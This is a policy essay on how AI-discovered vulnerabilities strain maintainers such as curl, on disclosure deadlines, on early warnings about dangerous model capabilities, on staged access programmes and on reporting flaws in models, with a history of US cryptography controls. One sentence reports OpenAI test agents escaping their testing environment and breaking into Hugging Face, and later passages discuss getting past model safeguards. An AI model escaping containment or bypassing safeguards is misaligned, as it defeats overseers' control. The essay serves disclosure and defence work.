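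He concedes that nobody has to join and that some maintainers asked for unchecked findings before the service existed. Anthropic said in October that it had sent out nearly 5,000 such findings. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225. Many of the duplicates were therefore probably among the unchecked reports, which no outside firm had reviewed.

### How curl coped with the flood

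OSS Scanner was only a small part of curl's load. AI had already helped the project, and in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg credited various AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. He says the invented flaws that once filled AI-written reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026. Curl instead received a large number of mostly accurate reports, which are harder to deal with because maintainers can't throw them away.

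In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They used the time to rest and to work on features they had neglected, and Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users, though he admitted it was too early to be sure. By late October reports were arriving at about ten a day, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026).

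curl then gave up secrecy for most flaws. Since 26 October it has asked people to report anything of low or medium severity on its public bug tracker, and it keeps only high and critical flaws private. More than 90% of past reports fell below the private threshold. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws. In exchange, anyone can help to assess a report or improve a patch. Outsiders with AI tools were already searching each published fix for mistakes, and he would rather they did so before the release.

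Bressers, who writes about open-source security, welcomed the change in *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026) and thought other projects should do something similar. The change makes sense if keeping minor flaws secret gives users little protection and takes up time that maintainers need for serious ones. The risk is that attackers sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and AI may make that easier.

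### Thirty days for a serious flaw

While curl was dropping embargoes for minor flaws, Anthropic decided to shorten them for all flaws it reports after human review. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, instead of the current 90 days for both. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, down from 45.

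Like Project Zero, Anthropic says that people now more often find the same flaw independently. It adds that the old deadline was based on how fast people could repair flaws, but models can now help write the patches.

The new deadlines do not apply to unchecked findings from OSS Scanner or to reports open on 1 January, which keep their old deadlines. The seven-day limit for flaws already under attack stays the same. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changing a technical standard. It also promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project.

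curl's serious flaw gives some idea of what 30 days demands. Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. They brought their next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. So an experienced team that treated the flaw as urgent would have met the new deadline by one day. It could probably have released a patch for this flaw alone sooner, but it chose to avoid rushed mistakes and fixed 21 other vulnerabilities in the same release.

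Other projects have already missed the longer deadline. Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago and has not published. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. A shorter deadline may help if the maintainers had time but no reason to hurry, but if they are as overloaded as curl's, it will mostly lead to the publication of unpatched flaws.

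### The load on the whole system

Glasswing accounts for very few of the published flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by 9 November, about 300 a day, and only 0.5% were for flaws credited to Anthropic. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Software makers also fix large numbers of flaws in their own products. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year.

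Most of the flaws in these totals were probably there already, and people have only now found and recorded them, so the doubling does not mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to the VulnCheck figures in Clubic's article. But that share of a doubled total is about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The count of exploited flaws for 2026 will probably rise, since attackers may take months to use a flaw.

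An administrator therefore has to pick out roughly one flaw in 70 from some 300 new records a day. The CVE system and the National Vulnerability Database are meant to help, but the database had a backlog even before the surge in new records. Some projects also leave scoring to others. curl assigns its own CVE numbers but doesn't publish scores on the standard ten-point scale, because its maintainers don't think they can score flaws properly without knowing how people use the software.

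The rules also make it hard for a project to reduce the number of records. Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a finder can appeal, and another organisation may then issue a CVE number anyway. He describes AI systems trying strange combinations of curl's options that no real application would use until something unexpected happens. Each such case that gets a CVE number adds work for every administrator who has to decide whether it matters.

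The critical disclosures of "Black October" added to this. In one week that month, Stenberg had to deal with two other problems besides the new reports about curl. A flaw let attackers run code through PHP, the language behind many websites, so he updated PHP on his own site. There was also trouble over certificates from eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, and he removed its three main certificates from the list that curl distributes.

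A critical disclosure does not always lead to attacks. Stenberg thought that the serious curl flaw, which became public that month, would rarely be exploitable outside a laboratory. The overall share of flaws that were exploited was still near 1.4% in mid-November, so there was no sign of a sudden rise in attacks after the October disclosures, although a few weeks is too short a period to rule one out. The disclosures did create immediate work for thousands of organisations, which had to check whether they were affected and install urgent updates alongside Microsoft's 1,400 fixes.

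### A simple queue

Between 22 May and 2 November, Glasswing's open-source reports arrived at a rate of about 150 a week, while maintainers released about 23 patches a week. The backlog of unpatched reports therefore grew by nearly 130 a week. If no more reports came in and maintainers kept patching at the same rate, clearing it would take almost four years.

A made-up project shows what could change this. Suppose its maintainers have 40 hours a week for security and receive 30 reports. Ten are duplicates, eight describe something that isn't a vulnerability and 12 are real. Checking a report takes one hour and repairing a real flaw takes five. The maintainers spend 30 hours checking, which leaves time for two repairs, and ten more real flaws join the backlog. The table compares some ways of helping them:

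| Change | Hours spent checking | Repairs per week | Backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 | +10 |
| Merge duplicates first | 20 | 4 | +8 |
| Outside triage removes duplicates and false reports | 12 | 5.6 | +6.4 |
| AI-written patches cut a repair to two hours | 30 | 5 | +7 |
| Outside triage and AI-written patches | 12 | 14 | −2 |

Merging duplicates doubles the number of repairs without anyone writing code faster, but the backlog still grows under each of the first three changes. Combining triage with AI-written patches stops the growth, because maintainers have more time and get more done in each hour. Even then, the project needs 60 weeks to clear a backlog of 120 flaws, which it would build up in 12 weeks without help.

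Each of these changes has a drawback. Triage moves the checking from maintainers to other reviewers, and Anthropic's own reviewers have fallen far behind. OSS Scanner moves it back to the maintainers, which suits projects with spare hours but harms the rest. Two hours for a repair may also be too short, since curl's maintainers usually had to rewrite the suggested patches.

The maintainers could also limit the number of reports, as curl did in July. This gives them a rest, but the flaws remain in the software while finders hold the reports, and the chance that somebody else finds them keeps growing. Choosing which flaws to repair first is more useful. If attackers exploit 1.4% of the real flaws, they would exploit only about one flaw from every six weeks of reports, and two well-chosen repairs a week would be plenty. But nobody can reliably identify that flaw in advance, and the percentage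 may rise as exploits become easier to develop.

Users have a backlog too, because they still have to install the patches. A hospital that updates once a year is missing six months' worth of patches on average. If the project releases two a week, that is 52 patches. If triage and AI raise the rate to 14 a week, it is 364, and attackers can use each one to find a flaw. Faster repair would move much of the backlog from the maintainers to the hospital. With automatic weekly updates, the hospital would be missing only about seven patches on average, even at the higher rate.

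## What should AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities and model flaws?

An AI developer is usually the first to know what its own model can do, sometimes months before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas software maintainers often learn about a flaw from a stranger. The developer's tests may show that the model has a dangerous skill. The model may also find weaknesses in other people's software, and somebody may find a flaw in the model itself, such as a way past its safeguards. Weaknesses in other people's software go through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, as the curl reports did, but the routes for reporting a dangerous skill or a flaw in a model are newer and much less settled.

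A warning about a model's dangerous capability can help defenders prepare, even though it doesn't identify a specific flaw to patch. If a developer announces that its model can attack medical imaging software, the maintainer of an image library won't know which line to fix, but will know that someone may soon find any flaws in the library. A hospital that updates its X-ray viewer only once a year also has a reason to update it more often.

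### The 2024 plan for an early warning system

In June 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a plan for warning about dangerous AI capabilities. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI after interviewing 66 experts.

Under the plan, whoever discovers a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator. The finder would often be the developer, but it could also be an outside testing organisation such as METR, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The coordinator, preferably a US government office that Congress assigns to the role, would decide which reports matter and pass them to defenders who can act on them. A report about hacking would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one about bioweapons might go to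 the Department of Health and Human Services. Some defenders are private companies, such as firms that make DNA to order and cloud providers, which can refuse to run a model.

O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a company that finds, partway through a training run, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

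Something like this happened in 2026, except that Anthropic did most of the coordinating itself and an open-weight equivalent appeared in under five months.

The plan works only if attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. It is hard to warn thousands of hospitals without also warning attackers, so once a warning goes beyond a small group, any remaining time for defenders comes from restricting access to the model.

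Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company worried about liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as AI-generated flaw reports have overwhelmed maintainers. Another might report nothing because it isn't sure the law would protect it.

A companion memo, IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, proposes the Bureau of Industry and Security as the coordinator and would make developers' reports compulsory. The bureau also administers US export controls, so developers would be reporting to an office that can restrict their sales. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, has no such power over the companies that talk to it. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why reporting to the bureau might worry developers. Anthropic said the government's letter gave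 no specific details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. A company that expects a report to end in a sudden ban has a reason to test less or to describe the results vaguely.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. If developers could predict the consequences of a report, they would have less reason to avoid making one.

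### What developers and governments disclose now

The IAPS plan would have built on a 2023 executive order that required some developers to report test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the government opened in July 2026, is for software flaws. Developers therefore still make many of the decisions about when to give a warning and what to include in it.

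AI developers usually disclose this information in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be very detailed, but developers normally publish them on the day of release, which leaves no time to prepare before the model is available.

OpenAI gave earlier notice of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after first warning the public but only two days after the rating was confirmed.

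OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identifies Astra as the first model the company has placed at this level. The rating is useful because it triggers stronger safeguards and alerts everyone else that the threat has changed. However, OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its own model had reached it. A developer might rate a model too low to avoid delay, or too high because a frightening rating can help advertise the model.

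The rating also doesn't show which defenders are in most danger. A hospital that reads about Astra still has to work out for itself whether its X-ray viewer is at risk. Under the IAPS plan, the coordinator and the responsible agency would do that work.

Government evaluators provide a check on the companies. AISI's July study of open-weight models let people compare developers on the same tests, which a company's own system card seldom does fairly. Evaluators can also report that a capability is missing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes joint US and British tests of Kimi K3, in which the model never ran code of its choice on any of 41 exploit-building tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. Such a result can keep defenders from wasting effort on a false alarm.

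Evaluators may have to wait until a model is released, though. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights became publicly available to download. By then the warning could help people respond to the model, but it was too late to influence Z.ai's decision to release it.

### What the law requires developers to report

New laws make some disclosures compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use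 internally. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, announcing a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes a threshold for the computing power used to train it. Article 73 of the act, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an example of compulsory incident reporting, sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices.

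Most of these deadlines start after something has gone wrong. If a model builds exploits in a company's laboratory but nobody has been attacked, there may be no incident to report. California's summaries of internal risk come closer to an early warning because they can cover a model before its release. The EU's computing threshold also gives early notice, but only of a model's size. It would not reveal a gain like that of GLM-5.3, which learned to build exploits through further training of an existing base model. None of these duties guarantees that a hospital or a software maker will hear about a danger in time to prepare.

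### Staged access as a form of disclosure

Defenders can learn more from access to a model than from any report, because they can run the model on their own code and see what an attacker would find. Staged access is therefore a form of disclosure as well as a restriction, and whoever chooses the first users also chooses who gets the most useful form of warning.

Anthropic chose the participants in Project Glasswing. The launch partners in April 2026 included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

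In June, after working with the existing partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included companies in power, water and healthcare, sectors largely missing from the first group.

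Since 6 October, defenders have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
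| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Members of Glasswing moved to Specialized Access, where Anthropic now reviews every application together with the US government. The volunteer who maintains the image library could apply for Defense Access with a passport and a phone, though he would need a paid Claude plan. A small firm that tests other companies' security could apply for Red Team Access, but without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, it would need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work.

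OpenAI tried from the start to give more people access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks users' identities, after which the model refuses fewer of their requests. The programme still forbids data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company added levels in April, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided its wider Daybreak programme into two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models.

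Verification became more valuable with Astra because OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking functions and warned that the public version's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users may be asked to review a flagged action, whereas a task running through the programming interface stops.

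### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 but held them back for two weeks, during which it used staged access. Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's hacking skill developed faster than the company expected as training expanded.

Z.ai itself chose the partners that got early access. It had tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that these tests confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. It does not say whether the testers were also the early-access partners.

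Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Z.ai could enforce this restriction on its own service, but Axios reported that the company accepted it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

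The weights came out on 28 August. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that the licence requires a security review only if an organisation has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer the model as a service. The requirement may make a large cloud company more careful, but criminals who download the weights can ignore it.

The two-week delay was long enough to test the model and give selected partners a head start, but too short for most coordinated repairs. If a partner reported a flaw on the first day with a 30-day deadline, the deadline would fall 16 days after the weights were released. curl, which is better organised than most projects, took 29 days to publish the fix for its serious flaw. The delay set a useful precedent, but a future one would have to be considerably longer to give ordinary software makers time to respond.

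### Should companies choose which defenders to protect?

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Anthropic's approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai competes with Anthropic, but the complaint is reasonable. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including Amazon and Google, are also investors in Anthropic. They run software that billions of people use, so there were good reasons to include them, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the business relationship affected their selection.

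In July, Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's test agents, which had escaped from their testing environment. The company says that the leading US models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run without anyone's permission.

One reply is that if general release is too dangerous, somebody has to choose who gets access, and the developer can do so fastest because it already knows the model. This was a good argument in April, when Anthropic expected others to catch up within months and no public body was ready to take over. It justifies an emergency decision better than a permanent arrangement.

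Defenders outside the programme also benefit from it. If Microsoft uses a restricted model to find a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the patch is safer, so it makes sense to start with software that reaches 100 million people. But the programme does little for a hospital whose X-ray viewer comes from a small company outside it, and nothing for a mistake in the hospital's own network. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion were at most about one in a thousand of them.

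Open applications with published criteria are fairer than invitations and let in defenders the company would not have thought to invite. But Anthropic still decides who meets the criteria, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also reviews the new application.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could hear appeals and give places to defenders who are important but not profitable. If one government chose the participants instead, it could exclude foreign hospitals and power companies that depend on the same software as American ones. In June, the US government's order cut off every foreign national at once. An independent body would need members from several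 countries to avoid this, and it would probably decide more slowly than a company.

### When the flaw is in the model

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that let a system break a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A model that gives dangerous help it should have refused has a flaw even if nobody has used the answer. They call it an incident when real harm follows.

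A flaw in one model is often present in others. Developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the same weakness can appear in models from companies that have never shared code. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023 with a class of attacks that worked against many language models. One developer may also have built on another's model weights or trained on that model's answers. A single model can also appear in many products. People use Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' software, and whether a flaw appears may depend on which of these they use.

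Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot correct a flaw in every copy. The model card for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month, three versions that other people had trained further and 37 compressed versions. One company may download a model many times, so the download count is not a count of users, but Z.ai clearly could not contact everyone who has a copy.

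Reporting a flaw in such a model is still worthwhile because companies that offer the model to customers can add their own filters, and the developer can avoid the same mistake in the next version. The report is of limited use to a determined attacker because people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway, as NIST noted of GLM-5.2.

### Forms, routing and legal protection

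A researcher who finds a flaw in several models may have to report it several times. For their FLARE-AI project, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and four did not coordinate with other organisations. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or the product in which the researcher used it. Developers need these details to reproduce the problem.

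FLARE-AI connects these systems through a single form, without replacing them. The form first asks a few questions to classify the problem, then shows only the relevant fields. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are compulsory. The researcher can download the finished report and send it herself, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Every recipient gets the same information in a format that its software can read. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The conditional questions are a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted more detail.

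Sending a report to many recipients saves time but makes a leak more likely, as it does for software flaws. A standard form can't make a developer reply or fix anything. If it makes reporting much easier, developers may receive more reports than they can check, which has already happened to open-source maintainers. The form should at least make duplicates easier to recognise.

Researchers also need legal protection. AI companies' terms of use often forbid bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who does so to warn the company may lose her account or fear a lawsuit. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. They also called for standard reports and a shared system to distribute them, which FLARE-AI now tries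 to provide.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor or another developer can still take action. Some evidence, most clearly images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess whatever a company promises. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey included guidance for researchers on handling such cases. FLARE-AI adds guidance on them, but a researcher testing several companies' models would still need permission from each company or legal protection.

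### A worked report

Suppose a developer finds during training that a new closed model can attack medical imaging software. In its tests, the model builds a working exploit in 30 of 100 tasks, while its predecessor managed two. The developer plans to release the model on day 90. It could divide the information like this:

| Day | Government | Affected defenders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Test results and access to repeat the tests | | |
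| 10 | List of the companies the developer will warn | Makers of imaging software get a private warning and access to the model | |
| 30 | Results of the makers' first searches | Hospitals get advice to prepare for urgent updates | Notice that the capability exists, with the main test result |
| 90 | Full report, including sensitive details | More defenders can apply for access | Release, with a system card |

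The report to the government should state how many attempts each task took, what they cost, how much human help the model had and whether its safeguards were off. Without these details, officials can't tell whether 30 successes mean that a novice could attack a hospital or that an expert could work faster. The public notice leaves out the tasks and the exploits, but it must state that imaging software is at risk, because a general statement about "advanced cyber capabilities" would give a hospital no reason to act.

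The makers have 20 days with the model before the public notice. They won't repair everything by then, but delaying the notice further would leave hospitals unprepared. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months after the release, as AISI's figures suggest, an equivalent open-weight model will be available between about day 210 and day 300. The notice on day 30 gives hospitals at least 180 days to arrange faster updates, instead of the 120 they would have if they first heard of the danger at release.

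On day 100, an outside researcher finds a way past the released model's safeguards. She tries it on two rival models, within the rules of their safe harbours, and it works on one. She fills in a single form, which goes to both affected developers and lists the versions she tested, the safeguard that failed and the kind of help the models gave. She sends her evidence through a private channel.

The first developer confirms the flaw on day 102 and tells the government the same day, because the flaw exposes the capability the developer reported on day 3. The developer also tests whether other public models give the same help without any bypass. Officials need that comparison before considering an emergency order. In June, Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same work became public only after the order had taken effect.

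The first developer fixes the flaw on day 108, and its rival does so on day 125. On day 130 they publish which kind of safeguard failed, how long the weakness existed and whether their logs show any misuse. They leave out the prompts because companies that run related open-weight models may still be adding filters. If the logs had shown an attack on a hospital, the developer would have told the hospital immediately, without waiting for the fix.

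## What happened when cryptography and nuclear physics were kept secret?

Like AI developers, American cryptographers in the 1970s made discoveries that their government wanted to see before the public did. Nuclear physicists had argued among themselves in 1939 about whether to publish. The US government tried for about 25 years to control cryptography and then largely gave up. Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than cryptography, although much of the physics behind them became public early.

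### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Until the 1970s, governments had most of the expertise in ciphers, and two people had to share a key in secret before they could use a cipher. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

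The two strangers openly agree on a prime number p and a number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks a secret b and does the same with g^b. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the remainder of g^(ab), which becomes the key. If p is 23, g is 5 and the secrets are 6 and 15, they send each other 8 and 19 and both arrive at 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 19 has to work out one of the secrets, which is easy here but impractical if p has many hundreds of digits.

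This alarmed the NSA, which both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. An internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) says the agency regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the inventors had never seen secret material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society IEEE that publishing such work might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

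Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that he, not the university, would go to jail if convicted. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because a long court case would have been harder on them. No one was prosecuted. The Patent Office also put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, then lifted both in 1978 after protests.

By then three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had invented RSA, a cipher whose public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor that product can read messages encrypted with the key. The inventors offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one. The NSA had approved the grant that paid for this work because the proposal was too general for the agency's reviewers to see the threat.

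Inman sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress did not pass one, so he settled for voluntary review. From the early 1980s, authors could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal, and a committee of five would consider any dispute. Nobody had to take part or accept the agency's advice. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA objected to only two of the first 46 or so papers and resolved both cases with the authors.

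Wallerstein doubted that the system would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was competent to judge their work. The agency itself worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman later said that the system fell apart after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

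The NSA had more success weakening the ciphers people used. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and businesses adopted in the 1970s, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise left 1/256 as many to try. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. With 64 bits, the same search would have taken well over a year.

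### The Clipper chip and the export rules

In April 1993 the White House proposed putting the Clipper chip in telephones, to give the public strong encryption that police could still decrypt. The chip used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority.

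*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Critics did not want the government to hold everyone's keys, and they doubted that criminals would buy phones that the police could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later published the master-key weakness in locks, found a flaw in the chip. The chip attached a field to each call that let investigators identify the key, but it checked that field with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try false fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt.

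Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to the chip, but the government spent several more years promoting versions of key escrow in which private companies would hold the keys. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's economic case against key escrow was decisive, since customers abroad would avoid American products that the US government could unlock. That explanation fits the timing better, because the later versions fixed some of the chip's faults and still failed.

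The US government treated encryption software as a munition. In 1994 it normally refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, because the NSA could break 40-bit keys by trying every one. Large companies made a weaker version of each product for foreign customers. Companies that could not afford to make two versions sold the weaker one to Americans as well.

The export rules treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. When Phil Karn, an engineer, asked in 1994 to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing its code, the State Department allowed only the book. Phil Zimmermann, who had released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, spent three years under criminal investigation because copies had reached foreign users over the internet. In 1997 volunteers in Europe legally obtained a newer version of PGP by scanning its code from exported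 books.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish a cipher he had written. A majority of the judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. They objected in particular that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security and that no court could review the decision.

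The Bernstein ruling never became settled law, though people often remember it as the ruling that freed encryption. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

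### Why control failed

By 1999 more than 500 companies in nearly 70 countries outside the US made or sold encryption products, and a study at George Washington University found them about as good as American ones. A foreign criminal could therefore buy strong encryption, while ordinary users of exported American software often had weak encryption. Shops and banks were also moving onto the internet and needed to protect their customers' payments. The US government had raised the permitted key lengths in stages since 1996. In September 1999 it announced that it would remove nearly all limits on retail products, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

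This record mostly vindicates the critics. Kehl and colleagues, who worked for a group that campaigns for strong encryption, consider the vindication complete, but Inman said encryption spread abroad more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less than it expected. The slow spread was partly luck, because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first, but the export rules and weak standards may also have contributed. The value of the messages the agency kept reading is still secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm the restrictions did.

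Even Inman, who had worried in the 1970s about what good encryption would do to the NSA's eavesdropping, later changed his priorities. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could get good encryption to companies.

### The weak ciphers came back in 2015

Some of the harm came much later. In the 1990s, programmers gave web servers and browsers an "export-grade" mode with 512-bit keys to meet the export rules. Nobody needed it after 2000, but many server operators kept it so that their servers would still work with old software.

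In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on this export-grade mode. When a browser requested strong encryption from a website, an attacker on the network between them could change the request to one for export-grade encryption. The server then sent a 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could factor the key and then read passwords or change the page.

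The attack was practical even though factoring the key took hours and a visit to a website lasts minutes. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that the widely used Apache server software, by default, made one export-grade key at startup and kept reusing it. An attacker could therefore factor the key once and use it against every later visitor until the server restarted. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax service and the NSA.

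Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak keys on 3 March. The share later fell to 6.5%, but among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. A few large hosting networks probably caused most of the overall drop by fixing many servers at once, while thousands of separate site owners did little.

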